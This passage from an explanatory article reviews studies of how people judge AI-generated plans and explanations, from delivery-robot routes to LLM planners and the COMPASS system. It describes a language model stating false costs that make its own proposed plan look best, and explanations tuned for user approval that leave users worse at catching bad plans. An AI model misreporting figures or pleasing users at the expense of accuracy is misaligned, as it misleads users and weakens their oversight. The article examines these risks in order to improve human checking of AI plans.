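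How often such plans fail depends on the model. The two experiments below that name their planning model used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Both are now old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. LeanPlan showed in 2026 that a language model can help find provably shortest plans, but when a language model writes a plan on its own, no proof checker or search program confirms that the plan is the shortest.

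### A false travel time

Suppose a language model writes the explanation for Route A and gives Route B's travel time as 170 seconds instead of 240. The user prices everything correctly and gets 170 + 15 + 200 = $385 for Route B. That is less than the $390 for Route A, so they switch. Route B actually costs them $455, so they lose $65 on every delivery. Any stated time below 175 seconds would also have made them switch.

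The colleague who charges only $5 for a private area should switch, because Route B costs them $305 and Route A $330. If the explanation gives Route B's time as 270 seconds, which is 30 seconds too long, they calculate $335 for Route B and keep Route A.

The user will probably discover their mistake when the robot takes 240 seconds over a trip that should have taken 170, but the colleague probably won't, because the robot never drives Route B. The same is true of invented routes. If the explanation describes a nonexistent route that would cost the user $290, the user will ask for it and find out that it doesn't exist. If the invented route would cost $500, they will accept Route A and never ask. So the false figures that go undetected are mostly the ones that make the proposed plan look good.

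When a language model describes an alternative plan, the user can't assume that the plan exists or that its figures are right, and a sentence that gives the time as 170 seconds reads just as well as one that gives it as 240.

### Does the plan work, and is it the shortest?

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary study comparing GPT-4o with Fast Downward, a conventional planner that searches for the shortest plan. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Each person saw two plans under each of four conditions, decided whether to accept them, and rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7.

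All of Fast Downward's plans were correct and as short as possible. The researchers set the share of correct GPT-4o plans at half, so the study doesn't measure GPT-4o's planning ability.

| Condition | When people accepted or rejected the plan | Right answers (out of 2) | Trust before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | Before learning whether it was correct | 1.76 | 5.68, 6.27 |
| GPT-4o | Before learning whether it was correct | 1.52 | 3.97, 3.85 |
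| GPT-4o with an explanation | After reading the explanation | 1.76 | No significant difference from GPT-4o alone |
| GPT-4o with a chance to revise | After seeing the revised plan | 1.38 | 4.12, 4.45 |

With explanations, people judged 88% of GPT-4o's plans correctly, up from 76% (p = 0.02). But the explanations stated whether the plan was correct and, if it wasn't, what was wrong with it, such as a ball that the robot never moved. The researchers wrote them by hand, so they were true. The result mainly shows that most people follow a correct verdict, though they were still wrong 12% of the time. The study didn't test explanations that a language model writes about its own plan, which could contain a false verdict.

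People may also have scored higher with Fast Downward than with GPT-4o alone without checking any better. Someone who accepted every plan would judge both of Fast Downward's plans correctly but only one of GPT-4o's. The difference in scores also wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.071).

In the revision condition, people chose one of two steps, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. Trust was somewhat higher and accuracy somewhat lower than with GPT-4o alone, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume the revision fixed the plan's mistakes. That would be a worrying kind of overtrust, but the study is too small to establish it.

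These accuracy scores concern whether a plan works. The only explanation given for a correct GPT-4o plan was that it satisfied the goal conditions, which a plan can do while wasting steps. The paper's appendix contains an example, though the researchers don't comment on it. The robot starts in room 1 and has to take ball 3 from room 1 to room 2, ball 2 from room 3 to room 2, and ball 4 from room 2 to room 4. It can get from any room to any other in one move. In the language model's plan, the robot goes to rooms 2, 3, 2 and then 4, and takes ten steps.

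The robot can finish in nine steps if it carries ball 3 to room 3, picks up ball 2 with its other gripper, drops both in room 2, and takes ball 4 to room 4. No plan is shorter, because the robot has to pick up and drop each of the three balls and enter three other rooms. Every step of the ten-step plan is valid, so a person who checked it step by step would approve it.

### Explanations with a warning sign

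In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) studied wrong advice that came with flawed explanations. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks that left only one best route. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained why. About 30% of the suggested turns were wrong.

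The researchers wrote the explanations in advance and put a warning sign in each flawed one, such as a reference to the weather or rush hour. They taught participants most of these signs beforehand, so participants who read "Turn right because clear skies could impair our cameras" had a reason to go the other way.

In the first study, 30 people received explanations as sentences, highlighted pictures and decision trees. They preferred sentences, and accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with them than with highlighted pictures. However, the researchers noticed that people commonly struggled when they recognised a suggestion as wrong but the suggested turn seemed to lead towards the goal. Some took the turn anyway, hoping it would be right this time.

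This study comes closer to testing optimality than the one with the balls, because a good suggestion was the next step on the shortest route. But participants only had to spot an irrelevant word and didn't have to compare routes. An explanation that gives a false travel time contains no such word, so people would probably find ordinary false explanations harder to detect than these.

### Approving a plan before it runs

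Many assistants built on language models now show the user a plan before carrying it out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the plans. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, supervise each action, do both or do neither.

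Taking part helped people fix imperfect plans and mistakes in carrying them out, although it made the plan worse on some tasks. It didn't improve people's judgement of when to trust the outcome. For plans, He and colleagues counted trust as well placed if a person trusted a plan that experts had given full marks or distrusted any other plan. The researchers suspect that plausible but wrong plans misled people.

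A plan got full marks if it covered every requirement with the right details. One task was to plan a morning flight from London to Amsterdam and a return that night. A plan could get full marks without finding the cheapest or most convenient flight, so these results concern correctness and trust but not whether a plan was the best option.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried to make people review plans more carefully. Their 214 participants saw AI plans for writing tasks and drafts that followed those plans. Three of the five plans had a planted error: an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Before giving a final verdict, one group picked a step and worked out what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if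 it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort, but participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking neither, or even worse.

The errors here were mistakes in the plan, not mismatches with anyone's cost preferences, but the question about assumptions would work well for a delivery route. If the robot chooses Route A over a 60-second detour that avoids four private areas, it must be treating avoiding each area as worth less than 15 seconds. A user who works that out can compare it with how much extra time they would accept to avoid one. Asking what would happen if a corridor on Route A were blocked tells them much less about whether Route A is best.

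Showing people the assumptions may not work as well as making them find the assumptions themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of the agent's actions, people missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. More confidence with little gain in accuracy is a problem for a user who has to approve plans. However, the tasks were too different from the writing tasks for a direct comparison.

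People can also miss false details in a clear layout. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed an agent's finished work either in a chat or as a workflow, which shows how the steps connect. The workflow helped more when the error was visible in its structure. It helped little when the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a real European location. A wrong travel time for Route B is the second kind of error, because the comparison with Route A looks complete even though the number is false.

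### Leaving the planning to a solver

Designers can avoid much of this by using a conventional planner to calculate the plan, the alternatives and their costs, and the language model only to put the results into words. The conversational system for planning a family's day works roughly like this, and a separate program finds the conflicts between goals.

The language model can still miscopy a figure, so another program should check each number in the text, and what it refers to, against the planner's output. For example, "Route A takes 240 seconds" gives a real figure for the wrong route. It would be safer to have the program insert the numbers, as in the fixed sentences of the delivery-robot experiment. Both methods would still miss the problem with "Route B saves 60 seconds but is a little more intrusive", which contains no false number but leaves out the six extra private areas that cost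 our user $120. A plain table of all three amounts next to the text would fix that.

Some tools mark unreliable details. In *PlanGlow* (Chun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), nine of ten people who had used AI to make study plans reported problems such as errors or vague explanations. The researchers' tool labels each recommended video as valid or invalid. The label can help a learner avoid a broken recommendation, but it doesn't show that the video is the best choice for them. The 24 people who tested the tool compared its usability, explanations and controls with those of other tools, but the study didn't measure how accurately they judged plans.

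A language model can also introduce mistakes before the solver starts. Vázquez and colleagues propose COMPASS, a system in which a language model turns a written description of a job into a file for a planner. They tested three models from 2025 on 20 versions each of a construction job and a farming job. The planner could read every file, and it found a plan for every farming file. For the construction job, it found plans for all 20 of DeepSeek-V3.2's files but for only 4 each of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

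Vázquez and colleagues blame incomplete descriptions. In one version, nobody on the team could do the finishing work. But if all three models worked from the same descriptions, it is hard to see why only DeepSeek's files led to a plan. Those files may have given a worker an ability that the description didn't mention, although the researchers inspected them and report that all the relevant information was preserved. If they did add an ability, the planner returned a sound plan for a team that doesn't exist, and an optimality certificate would not reveal the problem. The researchers say users must make sure the descriptions are complete, for example by having a person check them after the planning stage and before the system writes explanations.

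### Writing explanations that users accept

After the planner has found its plans, COMPASS adapts the explanation to the user without changing the plans. It chooses a long or short version, a formal or casual tone, and one of three layouts.

COMPASS makes these choices with a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for making decisions when some of the relevant facts are hidden. The hidden facts here are the user's attention and understanding, which another program is supposed to estimate. The process selects the options with the highest expected value, where the value of an option is

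5 + 15 × κ × r^0.88

κ is 1 if the option suits the user's state of mind, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. r is the estimated chance that this type of user accepts an explanation with that option. It equals the number of past acceptances plus one, divided by the number of all past responses plus two.

In the researchers' example, AI experts had accepted 29 explanations written as paragraphs and rejected 8, so r was 30/39, or about 0.77. Later, the totals were 34 accepted and 57 rejected, so r fell to 35/93, or about 0.38. If paragraphs suit the user, the value of a paragraph drops from about 16.9 to 11.3, and COMPASS switches to a step-by-step list.

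Vázquez and colleagues argue that a single explanation can't suit a roboticist, a finance manager and someone with no technical background. Asking each of them what they want takes effort, and people's stated preferences are often inconsistent. The same expert may also need a shorter explanation when tired. The argument is reasonable, and it applies to checking too, because users can't check a plan with an explanation they don't understand.

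COMPASS optimizes its explanations for user acceptance. Users accept or reject the explanation rather than the plan, so someone who likes an explanation and then approves a bad plan gives the system the same feedback as someone who uses the explanation to catch a bad plan. If most people accept short explanations, COMPASS will learn to write short ones, even if they omit the number of private areas. The printed prompt also includes an instruction to present "the best Pareto solution" but doesn't specify how much extra cost a higher chance of success is worth, which determines which solution is best.

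The user study doesn't show whether adapting an explanation helps people check a plan, because none of its 32 participants had to decide whether a plan was correct or optimal. They rated an explanation, chose the detail, tone and layout they preferred, and then rated a new version. For the construction job, the 15 AI experts raised 21 of their ratings and lowered 10. The 13 non-experts raised 16 and lowered 13, and the four finance and management experts raised 3 and lowered 7. Most participants said the new version helped them understand the solution better, but that may be partly because it was the second explanation they had read. Participants also chose the settings themselves, so the study didn't test how well COMPASS infers what a user needs.

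The second driving study by Silva and colleagues provides more direct evidence. It compared ways of choosing the type of explanation for each of 60 people. When the program followed only a person's preferences, people gave more positive feedback during the drive, but also accepted more wrong suggestions and took more unnecessary steps, than when it balanced their preferences against their past mistakes. Only 12 people took part in this comparison, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a system trained to please its users can make them worse at checking.

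The driving program needed to know the right turn at every junction to count mistakes. A delivery robot doesn't know which route is right for a user if it doesn't know that user's prices. But it could give the user a few practice routes with assigned prices, as in the delivery-robot experiment, and then keep the style of explanation that helped the user judge both good and bad plans most accurately.
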